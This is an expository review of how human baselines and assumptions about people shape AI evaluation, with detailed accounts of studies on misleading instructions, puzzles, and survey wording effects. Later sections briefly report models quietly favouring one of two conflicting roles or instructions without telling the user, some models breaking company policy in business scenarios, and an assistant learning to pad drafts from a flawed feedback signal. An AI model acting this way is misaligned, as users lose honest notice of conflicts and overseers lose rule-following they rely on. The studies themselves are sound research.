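# Testing assumptions about human behaviour, and the reliability of human baselines, in AI evaluation

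## How claims about people enter AI evaluation and training

Researchers test what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring the results. A score means little on its own, so they usually compare it with a claim about people, such as what a person would score on the same test, how a person would react to the same instruction, or what a person would want from the answer. A human baseline is a score or pattern of answers, supposedly from people, against which researchers compare a model. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a convention in machine learning that a problem counts as "solved" once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline.

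Some human baselines come from an experiment in which people did the task. Others come from an older paper, a few colleagues, or the researcher's own sense of what anybody would do. If nobody has given people the task, a claim about how they would do it is assumed human behaviour, however obvious it sounds. The claim may well be true, but it plays the same role in the argument as a measurement would, and a reader often can't tell which of the two supports the conclusion.

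### Four uses of a claim about people

Claims about people sometimes serve as the standard for calling a model's behaviour "human-like". Suppose a chatbot gets a question that contains an irrelevant sentence, and answers as if the sentence weren't there. A researcher might conclude that the chatbot doesn't read instructions the way people do. That follows only if the sentence would change how people answer, but in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), people mostly ignored irrelevant instructions too. When the claim about people is false, researchers mark a model down for something people also do, or call a trait human-like when people lack it.

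A claim about people can also supply the score that an AI system is compared against, as in headlines saying that a chatbot gives better medical answers than doctors. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) discusses a 2023 study behind claims of this kind. The researchers took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where physicians answer strangers, put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5, and had raters judge both sets of replies. The raters called 78% of the chatbot's replies good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. Because the baseline was physicians posting on a forum, the result doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a doctor who has the patient in the room. A baseline that is too low makes an ordinary system look superhuman. Setting it too high can hide the fact that a system has already overtaken people, which is the worse mistake if the test is meant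 to warn of a dangerous skill.

Language models also stand in for people inside tests. A company that wants to know whether its maths tutor works could recruit students, or it could have a second language model, called a user simulator, play the student. Similarly, a simulated respondent is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer a survey or experiment as a person would. Simulators are appealing because human evaluations are hard to replicate and it is hard to keep the same pool of users from one round to the next, as *SimulatorArena* (2025) points out. *SimulatorArena* also compared simulated users with real ones, using 909 conversations by 107 people, and found the simulated users noticeably different, often too wordy and too polite. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models told to play users often diverge from how people behave. A tutor that does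 well with a simulated student who explains his confusion politely and at length may therefore be useless to a real student who types "idk".

Some evaluations still use AI models to simulate users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5, which its developers chose after five in-house experts rated the realism of six candidate models without knowing which was which. These ratings are some evidence of realism, but a simulator could seem realistic to experts and still lead to the wrong verdict on an assistant. Kulveit and colleagues expect current simulators to underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of users, and would use them only for early screening.

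Finally, developers use claims about people to produce the training signal, the feedback from which a model learns. Suppose an assistant shows a user two drafts of an email and the user clicks one. Developers can train on many such clicks using a preference model, a formula for how people choose between options, to infer what people want from what they picked. If users click the longer draft because it looks like more work went into it, but the formula treats the click as proof that longer is more useful, the assistant learns to pad its drafts. This kind of error is harder to correct than a bad baseline, because it affects the model's behaviour rather than a number in a table. Webson and colleagues warn against training models to mimic unchecked assumptions about people. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that developers should know what a signal extracted from usage logs measures before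 optimising against it.

*Wrong Together* (2026) notes that user simulators support both the training and the evaluation of dialogue systems. If both rely on the same false assumption about users, the fault it causes in training will pass the evaluation. *Wrong Together* holds that researchers must also check statistical corrections to simulated results against human evidence, so the corrections don't remove the problem by themselves.

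### Who takes the test, and under what conditions

When researchers do collect a human baseline, they try to give people and models the same items, instructions, examples, tools and chances to re-read or retry. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for the same instructions, response format, tool access and any worked examples. The worked examples are easy to mismatch. Researchers give a model no worked examples in zero-shot testing and a few in few-shot testing.

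Zero-shot testing is unusual for people. To approximate it, Webson and colleagues gave each participant a single test question and asked all the control questions afterwards, a set-up they call "perhaps even contrived". Most psychology experiments let people practise, which can make comparisons with models uneven. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes comparisons in which people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while the model answers without preparation.

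Test conditions can't be matched perfectly for people and models, because people get tired and remember earlier questions, while a model doesn't tire and can start afresh each time. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can build software agents, claims only to match conditions "as closely as practicable". Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and the same scoring procedure as the AI system. They could also use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, as many people probably would for this work now. The "human" score therefore measures a person and an AI working together, and can't show how well an unaided person would do.

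Human baselines also depend on who takes part. Many rely on crowd workers, who do short tasks or answer surveys for pay through an online platform such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI researchers tend to use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or a crowd-sourced sample. A claim of "human-level" ability then depends on the particular people as well as the benchmark (a standard set of test items). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. These details would help a reader notice a bad baseline, though reporting them doesn't improve its quality.

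### Typical, best and correct

Suppose most adults get six riddles right on a ten-riddle quiz, a few get nine, and the answer key contains one mistake. A model that scores nine is well above the typical adult and level with the best. It may also have answered all ten correctly and been marked wrong on one because of the mistake in the key. "Human performance" could refer to a comparison with typical adults, the best adults or the answer key, and people arguing about AI often switch between these meanings.

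Burnell and colleagues propose defining the typical person using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would report the share of that sample that a system outperforms. A system above the median on every faculty they list would match at least half the sample on each, and a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would match almost everyone. They considered using the sample's maximum score instead, but the error margin of a maximum is hard to estimate.

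Some tests use the maximum anyway, for a sensible reason: they are about expertise. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, and had at least two attempt each task. The expert baseline is the best human attempt per task. A figure like that depends on how many people tried. If each expert has an even chance of solving a task, and their successes are independent, then at least one of $n$ experts solves it with probability

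$$1-(1-0.5)^n,$$

which is 75% for two experts and about 94% for four. The experts haven't improved at all. A majority vote, which scores the answer that most of several people gave, has a milder effect of the same sort: three people who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions will be right 78% of the time by vote, provided their mistakes are independent. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the model's.

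A claim about what a typical person can do also has to specify a population. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Romero and colleagues give an average of about 70% for experts in the relevant field, a score few people outside those fields would come close to. They propose measuring difficulty against the whole world's population. If a fraction $p$ of that population would answer an item correctly, its difficulty is $-\log_B p$, so with a base $B$ of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. Because nobody has tested the whole world, they start from real scores on existing tests and ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took them to everyone else. When they checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from a subgroup's, the best version had low errors. This supports the method within the tested samples, but for people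 no such test has reached, the baseline is partly a language model's estimate of what people can do.

A benchmark's official answer can differ widely from what people say. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) examined nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social reasoning, each with a single official answer per item. They drew 30 items from each and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people on Prolific, who rated the answer options from 0 to 100. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions but 45% for judging whether a remark is supportive, below the 50% that guessing would give. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" had the official label "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of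 100 for supportiveness.

So a model that agreed perfectly with those labels would be unlike most people. Ying and colleagues chose these benchmarks because the subjects are matters of judgement, and they don't extend the criticism to mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on what people think. They distinguish human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also requires similar errors, doubts and spread of answers. A majority vote discards the variation researchers need to assess whether a model is human-like. For example, people split over whether a photographed dress was blue and black or white and gold, and most were sure of their own view. A single label would leave out one group's answer, and an average wouldn't represent anyone's.

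### Inflated people and hidden abilities

Researchers who study animals have long confused the best human performance with typical human performance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (Buckner, 2013) defines as tying the criteria for a mental ability to an exaggerated sense of what humans typically do. His example is a dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to represent what others see, want or believe. Sceptics demanded an abstract ability that works across many kinds of situations, yet one leading sceptic conceded that people don't rely on it in most everyday interactions. Buckner distinguishes a vague default standard, typical human performance, and the highest range of human performance. The error is to count only the highest range as the "genuine" ability while assuming that people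 routinely reach it.

The proposed remedy comes from David Hume, who held that an explanation of any mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. In practice, this means being as sceptical of human results as of animal ones. Buckner grants that inflated standards sometimes lead to the right verdict, but objects that they do so on too little evidence.

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) applies the point to AI, where researchers had brought very little of this scepticism to scoring humans. For example, critics said that neural networks need vast numbers of training images while a child learns from one encounter. Buckner estimates that a fair count for the child would be in the tens of thousands. At ten images a second, roughly the lower limit for seeing continuous motion, ten minutes with a new toy gives 6,000 views, and the brain replays experiences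 during sleep. The estimate is rough because nobody knows exactly what should count as one example for a child, but a count of one is hard to defend. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how the same bias might enter grammar tests, with researchers expecting near-perfect scores from a model before crediting it with human-like ability, while overlooking people's mistakes.

One respectable reason to overlook people's slips is that performance can differ from competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support,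 so they evidently expect things to fall. Some failures do reflect missing knowledge. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely lacked the vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, but he never acquired its grammar.

Firestone draws three rules from this for fair comparisons between people and machines:

- Put human limits on the machine, for instance by passing its images through a model of the human retina.
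- Put the machine's limits on people. Image classifiers used to label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which looked bizarre until researchers made people choose from the classifier's own labels; people then agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each party where identical treatment would be silly. Nobody pays laboratory rats in dollars.

A difference that remains after such adjustments deserves more weight. For example, people find it trivial to judge whether two shapes are the same, but image-recognition networks of the time performed at or near chance, and none of these rules accounted for the gap.

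Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that researchers apply the distinction between ability and performance almost entirely in one direction. Researchers ask whether a model that succeeds really has the ability, but seldom ask whether something else got in the way when a model fails. In a grammar test, for example, they can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can check which one the model treats as more probable. Checking the probabilities often gives better results, because the direct question also requires the model to judge grammar explicitly, which is a separate skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts this anthropocentric bias with anthropomorphism, the readiness to see human qualities in a model's output.

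One worry is that people can appeal to competence to excuse any failure. Buckner raises a related worry that people can define a competence in different ways, then mistake a disagreement over which definition is interesting for a disagreement about facts. The best protection seems to be identifying the obstacle, removing it, and testing again, as in the Nim case. For some purposes, competence is irrelevant. Someone relying on an assistant at work has to deal with what it actually does, and Burnell and colleagues likewise separate what a system can do from what it will tend to do.

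Researchers check claims about people in several ways. Controlled experiments give people and models the same items and can refute a claim, though strictly only for the task and participants tested. Audits trace published human scores back to their origins and can show that a score is unreliable, but they do not supply a better one. New human studies do, but their cost often keeps samples small, and there is growing doubt about whether paid participants do the work themselves. Comparisons of simulated respondents and users with real ones measure how much the two differ, at least for the populations and tasks where real answers exist. Work on training examines what a model learns when its feedback is based on wrong assumptions about people.

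## Experiments that give people the same misleading instructions as models

In natural language inference, a person or model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. For instance, if nobody has found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq yet, it doesn't follow that somebody has found them. Researchers usually give a language model the two sentences in a template, which is a fixed wording with gaps for them, such as "Are we justified in saying that ...?" Around 2021, templates like this raised models' scores substantially. Many researchers supposed that the templates helped models the way instructions help people, by making the task clear.

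Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this explanation with deliberately bad instructions. Alongside proper templates, they wrote misleading ones that set a different task, such as judging whether the text was grammatical or was sports news. They also wrote irrelevant templates, which put a stray remark about fish stock or Middle English between the sentences, and null templates, which added no text. Models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters learned from a few examples just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Most also did about as well with at least one kind of misleading template.

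Some of the oddest results came from prompts with no examples. T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, scored 78% when asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

Webson and Pavlick took results like these as a serious reason to doubt that models understand instructions as people do. The argument relies on three assumptions about people:

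- They do better with a good instruction than with a misleading one.
- They do better with a good instruction than with an irrelevant one.
- They do better with any instruction than with none.

Most of the models fitted only the last of these. But the argument works only if people fit all three, and Webson and Pavlick hadn't tested the templates on people. For one comparison they used an existing result, in which adults learning an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes reached 60% accuracy within 18 trials. Many models struggled to reach 60% when they had to answer "cat" and "dog" instead of "yes" and "no". For irrelevant templates they relied on intuition. They found it "difficult to imagine" a person scoring 72% with a template that inserted a complaint about inflections, the word endings that English has mostly lost.

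### People take the same test

Webson and Pavlick then ran the missing experiment with Alyssa Marie Loo and Qinan Yu. They reused 22 templates, lightly edited for readability, and filled them with hand-picked sentence pairs to make 194 items.

| Kind of template | Example of the added text | Templates | Pairs per template | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Does this imply that ...?" | 5 | 12 | 60 |
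| Misleading | "Is the above text French?" | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Null | none | 2 | 12 | 24 |

A misleading template makes it hard to tell which task somebody is doing, since a "yes" could answer either the instruction or the inference question. In the original study, the two tasks often had the same answer, because a good summary of a passage also follows from it. For the human experiment, the researchers chose pairs for which the two answers always differed.

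In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, as with deer. The instruction is to say whether the passage shares lots of similar words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". Someone who follows the instruction finds every word of the sentence in the passage and answers "yes". Someone who treats the item as an inference task sees that the sentence contradicts the passage and answers "no". The researchers scored all answers as inference, so "yes" gets 0 and "no" gets 1. A low score on the misleading items therefore means that people followed the instruction.

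The participants were crowd workers in the US with approval ratings above 98% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each answered one test item and then four control items, two to check that they could do the misleading tasks and two to check that they could do inference. They got no feedback and earned 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers dropped 93 of the 597 responses because they came from people who finished all five questions in under about 33 seconds, which left 504. They gave the same test items to T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

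People mostly followed the misleading instructions. When the template asked whether two passages had the same meaning, people had an inference score of 0, meaning they all answered the question as asked. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1 on that template because they did inference every time, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 behaved more like people than the other models did, though its behaviour varied a lot between templates.

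Irrelevant text barely lowered people's scores. With the complaint about inflections they scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for T0++ and Flan-T5, 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.67 for GPT-3.5. People therefore exceeded the score that had been hard to imagine them reaching, though on easier sentence pairs. The assumption that people do better with good instructions than with irrelevant ones was false for these participants, but the other two assumptions held.

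These scores are too coarse to rank people against models. Each model was tested on 12 items with the inflections template, so 0.83 means ten right and 0.75 means nine. The 504 human responses were spread over 194 items, which is about 2.6 per item, or roughly 31 people for an irrelevant template if the exclusions fell evenly. A score of 0.79 from 31 people has a standard error of about 0.07. That puts it well above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, which is roughly what people would do if they had no idea how to follow the instructions.

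The control items help explain the low scores on misleading templates. When the researchers kept only the 384 people who got both inference controls right, the results barely changed, so the low scores weren't caused by an inability to do inference. Only 238 people, fewer than half, got both controls on the misleading tasks right, and this group followed the misleading instructions much more strictly on the test item. People therefore tend to follow misleading instructions, but with many exceptions. Some of these exceptions may be disagreements about the question, since people can reasonably differ over what counts as "lots of similar words".

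Past experience of language research might also affect how people respond. In a small pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in such research followed misleading instructions more closely than 67 people whom the researchers hadn't screened. Webson and colleagues considered this inconclusive and didn't exclude experienced workers from the main study. If the difference is real, some crowd workers may fall back on inference because earlier studies taught them to, which is much what researchers suspect of the models.

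### What changes when people see more items

A model often gets several examples before the test question, and people's behaviour could also change with practice. The same researchers ran a pilot in which undergraduates answered 32 items in a row, all with the same instruction. In one version, the researchers told eight participants after each answer whether it was right, judging it as an inference regardless of the instruction. In the other version, participants got no feedback.

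Students with an irrelevant instruction did almost as well as the student with a proper one, with or without feedback. Students told to judge paraphrases did so when they got no feedback, and scored much lower on inference. With feedback, they quickly changed their approach. One worked out that the second sentence didn't have to cover everything in the first, which is how inference differs from paraphrase.

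The instruction to judge grammar produced less consistent results. With feedback, one student worked out that the real question was whether the statement was true given the passage, while another never settled on a single task and scored much lower. Without feedback, students noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to doubt that the researchers were really asking about grammar. One wrote that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement" and answered on that basis.

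That student had been told to judge grammar but was doing inference instead, and nobody had corrected them. The same behaviour had made T0++ look so unlike a person. A handful of undergraduates can't show how common this is, but they show that it happens, and that people who follow an instruction on a single item may not keep following it through a longer session. Webson and colleagues concluded that no simple ranking of good, misleading and irrelevant instructions could describe what people do over many items.

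### How much of the original argument survives

People also did well with irrelevant instructions, so a model's success with them is no evidence that it is unlike people. However, T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 did inference even when clearly instructed to do something else, which was still evidence that they differ from people, at least when each person or model answered without practice.

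Both results come from one task, inference, which may be an unusually natural thing to do with two sentences. Webson and colleagues point out that this strengthens the result on misleading instructions, since people had to resist that default to follow them. But it weakens the result on irrelevant instructions. People who saw a passage, a remark about zoning and then a quoted sentence with a question mark had few other questions to answer, especially as the researchers had told them that each page contained a yes-no question. If the task had been less obvious, they might not have known what to do.

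*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) also provides some evidence of human defaults. People and models saw sentences that they could sort in two ways, for example by whether the sentence contained a proper noun or a negation. People saw the same input as the models, typed their answers, and took only one item each. When the instruction left out the category and two examples fitted both rules, people generally scored about 50%, as expected from guessing, but they scored 100% when negation was the intended rule. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people in a way that it doesn't to models. If so, how well people do with a useless instruction depends heavily on whether the intended task is the one they would choose anyway.

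The choice of items and participants also limits how widely the result applies. Webson and colleagues picked easy, unambiguous sentence pairs because they wanted to measure the effect of instructions, but people might rely more on instructions when the pairs are harder. The participants were all crowd workers in one country, with a small payment at stake. Tests of this kind have rarely included other groups of people, though Webson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joel Jang, Seonghyeon Ye and Minjoon Seo in which models scored well below 13-year-olds on negated instructions.

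Testing without practice is artificial for models as well as for people. Andrew Lampinen argued in a 2022 study, which compared models with people on nested grammatical structures, that a model trained only to imitate text may respond to a question with an answer, a blank for someone else to fill in or a joke. Instruction training reduces this problem, and Webson and colleagues agree with Lampinen that giving examples is probably a better way to find out what a model can do.

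Finally, equal scores don't establish that people and models reached their answers in the same way. A student in the pilot was confused to find the same irrelevant statement in every question, decided that it didn't matter, and looked for a logical link between the other sentences. A model could get the same score without making any similar decision. The experiment removes a reason to think that models differ from people, but it doesn't show that they're alike.

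### Newer models, mostly without people

The models in these experiments are now history. On instructions that conflict with the obvious task, a model's size turns out to matter a great deal. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give double the answer to a sum. They measured failure as

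$$P(\hat{y}^{\,\text{odd}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,\text{normal}} = y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and the two $\hat{y}$ terms are the model's answers under the odd and the normal instruction. In other words, they looked only at questions that the model gets right when asked normally, and counted how often it still gives the right answer after an instruction not to. Without that condition, a model too weak to answer the question would often pick a wrong option by accident and look obedient.

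On reading questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, failed in this way 95.72% of the time, and the largest, with 27 billion, failed 4.15% of the time. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model failed more often than the one with 9 billion parameters. Still, the 2021 results are a poor guide to how the larger models behave.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) covers a wider range of instructions that go against a model's training, such as writing code without comments or planting errors in a text. The best model, OpenAI's o3 at high effort, scored 75.66% in English. On tasks calling for deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 93.91% and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero, though both models were in use at the same time. These scores compare models with perfect obedience, which people might not achieve either, since writing a page of advice without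 a single paragraph break takes some concentration.

Familiar puzzles can have a similar effect to misleading instructions, because a model may solve the famous version instead of the one on the page. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, describe a model that read about a "permanently infertile" pair of rabbits, decided that the infertility must be temporary, and worked through the Fibonacci puzzle about breeding rabbits. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports stock answers of this kind across 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The caption to one puzzle states that a human can solve it instantly. That is probably right, but people are notoriously bad at trick questions, and a puzzle that looks like one could mislead them too.

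*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) considers the defence that brain teasers fool people too, and responds by giving the models worked examples. These generally helped, which suggests that some of the failures occurred because the models had no warning of a trick. But the experiment tested models, so it can't show how easily people are fooled.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested both people and language models on well-known riddles with the trick removed. In the usual version of one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Human adults outperformed the language models on the riddles without a trick, which supports the common intuition about how people handle puzzles of this form.

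Webson and Pavlick were troubled that models ignored irrelevant material, whereas *BanglaMATH* (2025) criticises Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 for using it. *BanglaMATH* added between one and four needless details to school maths problems, and the models worked them into their solutions. A remark about fish stock is plainly out of place, but an extra quantity in a maths problem looks as if it ought to be used, and plenty of schoolchildren would presumably use it. Experiments on distraction don't always check whether people would be distracted too. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), for example, used synthetic data and involved no human subjects.

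Instructions can also contradict each other. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting requests, such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that also had at least ten. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% at detecting such conflicts when asked to look for them, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But it alerted the user in only 45% of cases when it was just asked to carry out the instructions. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them 97.5% of the time.

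In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly, the models described the roles as incompatible in 72% of cases. While doing a task, they did so openly in only 22% of cases and hinted at some tension in another 36%. In the buyer-and-seller case, 48% of answers favoured the buyer outright and 14% the seller. The study included no experiments on people.

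It isn't obvious that people would do better than models. An employee with two incompatible orders might ask which one to follow, or might quietly pick one. A user who has made a mistake is better off hearing about it, and that is reason enough to want models to speak up, whatever people do. Evidence about people is needed only if someone claims that the models' silence is unlike human behaviour.

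### Crowd workers with the models' own prompt

In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) collected that sort of evidence for a different conflict, between a company's rules and its goals. In one scenario, a large customer will cancel its subscription unless the company builds a special feature that company policy forbids. The person or model must choose whether to follow the policy, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. Each scenario comes in a plain version and five others that each add a pressure to break the rule, such as private encouragement from an executive or a personal bonus for keeping the customer.

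The researchers recruited crowd workers aged 23 or over with work experience and had seven of them judge each of 1,200 scenarios, for 8,400 decisions in all. They included dummy scenarios that told workers which answer to choose, and excluded everyone who got these wrong. People read the same instructions as the models, but they only pressed a button, while the models also had to write out their reasons.

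Without added pressure, people complied 71.8% of the time and deviated 10.9% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss complied at similar rates, between 65% and 71%, but Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76% of cases. When a personal bonus was at stake, people's deviation rate almost doubled to 20.1%, while the rate for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss was between 0.6% and 4.0%. It would therefore have been wrong to assume either that people simply follow the rules or that capable models simply copy people.

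GPT-5 differs sharply from people in how often it breaks a rule for personal gain, and Kawarada and colleagues present the bonus as the point where models and people diverge. But GPT-5's overall pattern of choices was often further from people's under other pressures, partly because it escalates so many decisions, passing them upwards. The paper's overall measure compares how often people comply, deviate or escalate with how often a model does, and equals 1 when the two patterns are identical. Across the four business areas in the test, GPT-5 scored between 0.86 and 0.91 under the bonus, but as low as 0.69 under pressure from superiors and colleagues.

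People also disagreed with each other a lot. Agreement between workers was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas, so they don't treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. That seems sensible, although careless answers that the dummy scenarios failed to catch would also lower agreement. Comparing overall shares can hide differences between people and models. If people break the rule in one scenario and keep it in another, and a model does the reverse, the shares are identical even though the model disagreed with people both times.

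The bonus also couldn't tempt people and models in the same way, even though both read the same wording. The workers were imagining a reward they would never receive, and might behave differently with their own promotion at stake, while the model has no salary. The scenarios and the workers' instructions were in Japanese, and the workers had general work experience, so people in another business culture, or specialists in finance or hiring, might choose differently.

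## Experiments on how wording changes the answers of people and models

Researchers often fault language models for prompt sensitivity, which is how much their answers change when the wording or format of an instruction changes. If a question has one right answer and a model answers two versions of it differently, at least one answer is wrong, regardless of how people would respond. But critics often also say that the model can't have understood the question, because a person would have answered both versions alike. Survey researchers have been testing such claims about people since at least 1941.

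### What rewording does to people

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which some Americans were asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others were asked whether it should forbid them. According to *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), 62% would not allow the speeches but only 46% would forbid them, even though refusing to allow a speech amounts to forbidding it.

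This result is reported with two sets of figures. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives 75% and 54%, a gap of 21 points. These figures probably leave out people with no opinion, since the two sets fit together if about one person in six had none. Anyone comparing a model with Rugg's respondents has to choose the set that matches the model's test. If the model must answer yes or no, the larger, 21-point gap is the fairer comparison.

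Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser confirmed the asymmetry in 1981, but answers can shift in this way without people changing their minds. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that the word "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) argues from later experiments that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into answers to the two questions. Somebody who mildly dislikes such speeches might say no both to allowing them and to forbidding them.

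The order of questions can change answers even more. In a 1948 experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country to report home. The share was 73% among those who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters.

Klein and colleagues repeated both experiments in a study of 13 classic and more recent effects, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and ten of the effects held up overall. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, describe the "forbid" effect as unusually robust, with replications in ten countries and seven languages. The reporter question had a clear effect when Klein and colleagues pooled all the samples, but the effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the individual samples. A researcher who had run only one of those samples would probably have missed the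 effect, and anyone who checks a claim about people with one small study runs the same risk.

Silber and colleagues also tested a subtler change, which Schuman and Presser had tried in a 1974 telephone survey. When asked whether someone should "be allowed to speak" against religion, 65.8% of Americans said yes. When the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% did. Silber and colleagues put both versions to random population samples totalling 23,370 people in 11 countries. The effect appeared in the US, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six. They attribute this to how much each country values freedom. A model whose answers shift by six points when the word "freedom" is added therefore resembles Americans but not, say, Swedes, so it makes little sense to ask whether the shift is "human".

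People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers them. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023), survey respondents randomly received opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. According to *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, agreement bias raised the estimated share of people who hold some conspiracy beliefs by upward of 50%, so a belief held by 20% of people could show up as 30% in a poll. The effect was largest among people with strong political views in either direction, the young and the least educated. People also tend to favour the early answer options when they read a list, and the late ones when they hear it read aloud.

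Some large shifts are less relevant because the rewording changes what the question is about. In a March 2026 poll by the newsletter Strength In Numbers, net support (the percentage in favour minus the percentage against) for letting undocumented immigrants stay differed by 60 points between a question about "amnesty" and one about a "path to citizenship". That corresponds to roughly 30 people in every 100 switching sides. But a path to citizenship may come with conditions that amnesty doesn't, and people may have answered the two questions differently because they noticed this.

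### The same changes with language models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether rewording questions changes models' answers in the same way it changes people's. They made altered versions of questions from US opinion surveys. Most of the alterations cause a response bias in people, meaning a shift in their answers caused by how a question is asked rather than by what they think. Others, such as typos, shouldn't affect the answers.

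| Change to the question | What people tend to do |
|---|---|
| A statement to agree with replaces a neutral question | Agree more often |
| "Forbid" replaces "allow" | Refuse permission more readily than they forbid |
| The answer options appear in reverse order | Favour an option for its position |
| The options include "don't know" | Choose it if they would otherwise have settled for a middle answer |
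| The scale gains a middle option | Move to it from the mild answers on either side |
| The text contains typos or jumbled letters | Answer much as before |

The researchers sampled each model's answers to both versions many times. For each kind of change, they then worked out the average shift

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p'_i - p_i\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of question pairs, and $p_i$ and $p'_i$ are the shares of the model's answers to the original and altered question $i$ that go in the direction people are known to drift. A human-like model would have a clearly positive $\Delta$ for the first five rows of the table and a $\Delta$ near zero for the last. The typos are what make the test convincing. A model that drifts towards agreement might be imitating people, or it might just change its answers whenever the text changes, and only the second kind of model should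 be thrown off by a misspelling.

None of the nine models, all from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, behaved like people overall. Some shifted their answers significantly in the opposite direction from people, and those that shifted in the same direction were often sensitive to typos as well. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had extra training on human feedback, showed fewer of the human biases than the base versions but were more easily affected by typos. A model whose opinions matched the public's didn't necessarily react to wording as the public does.

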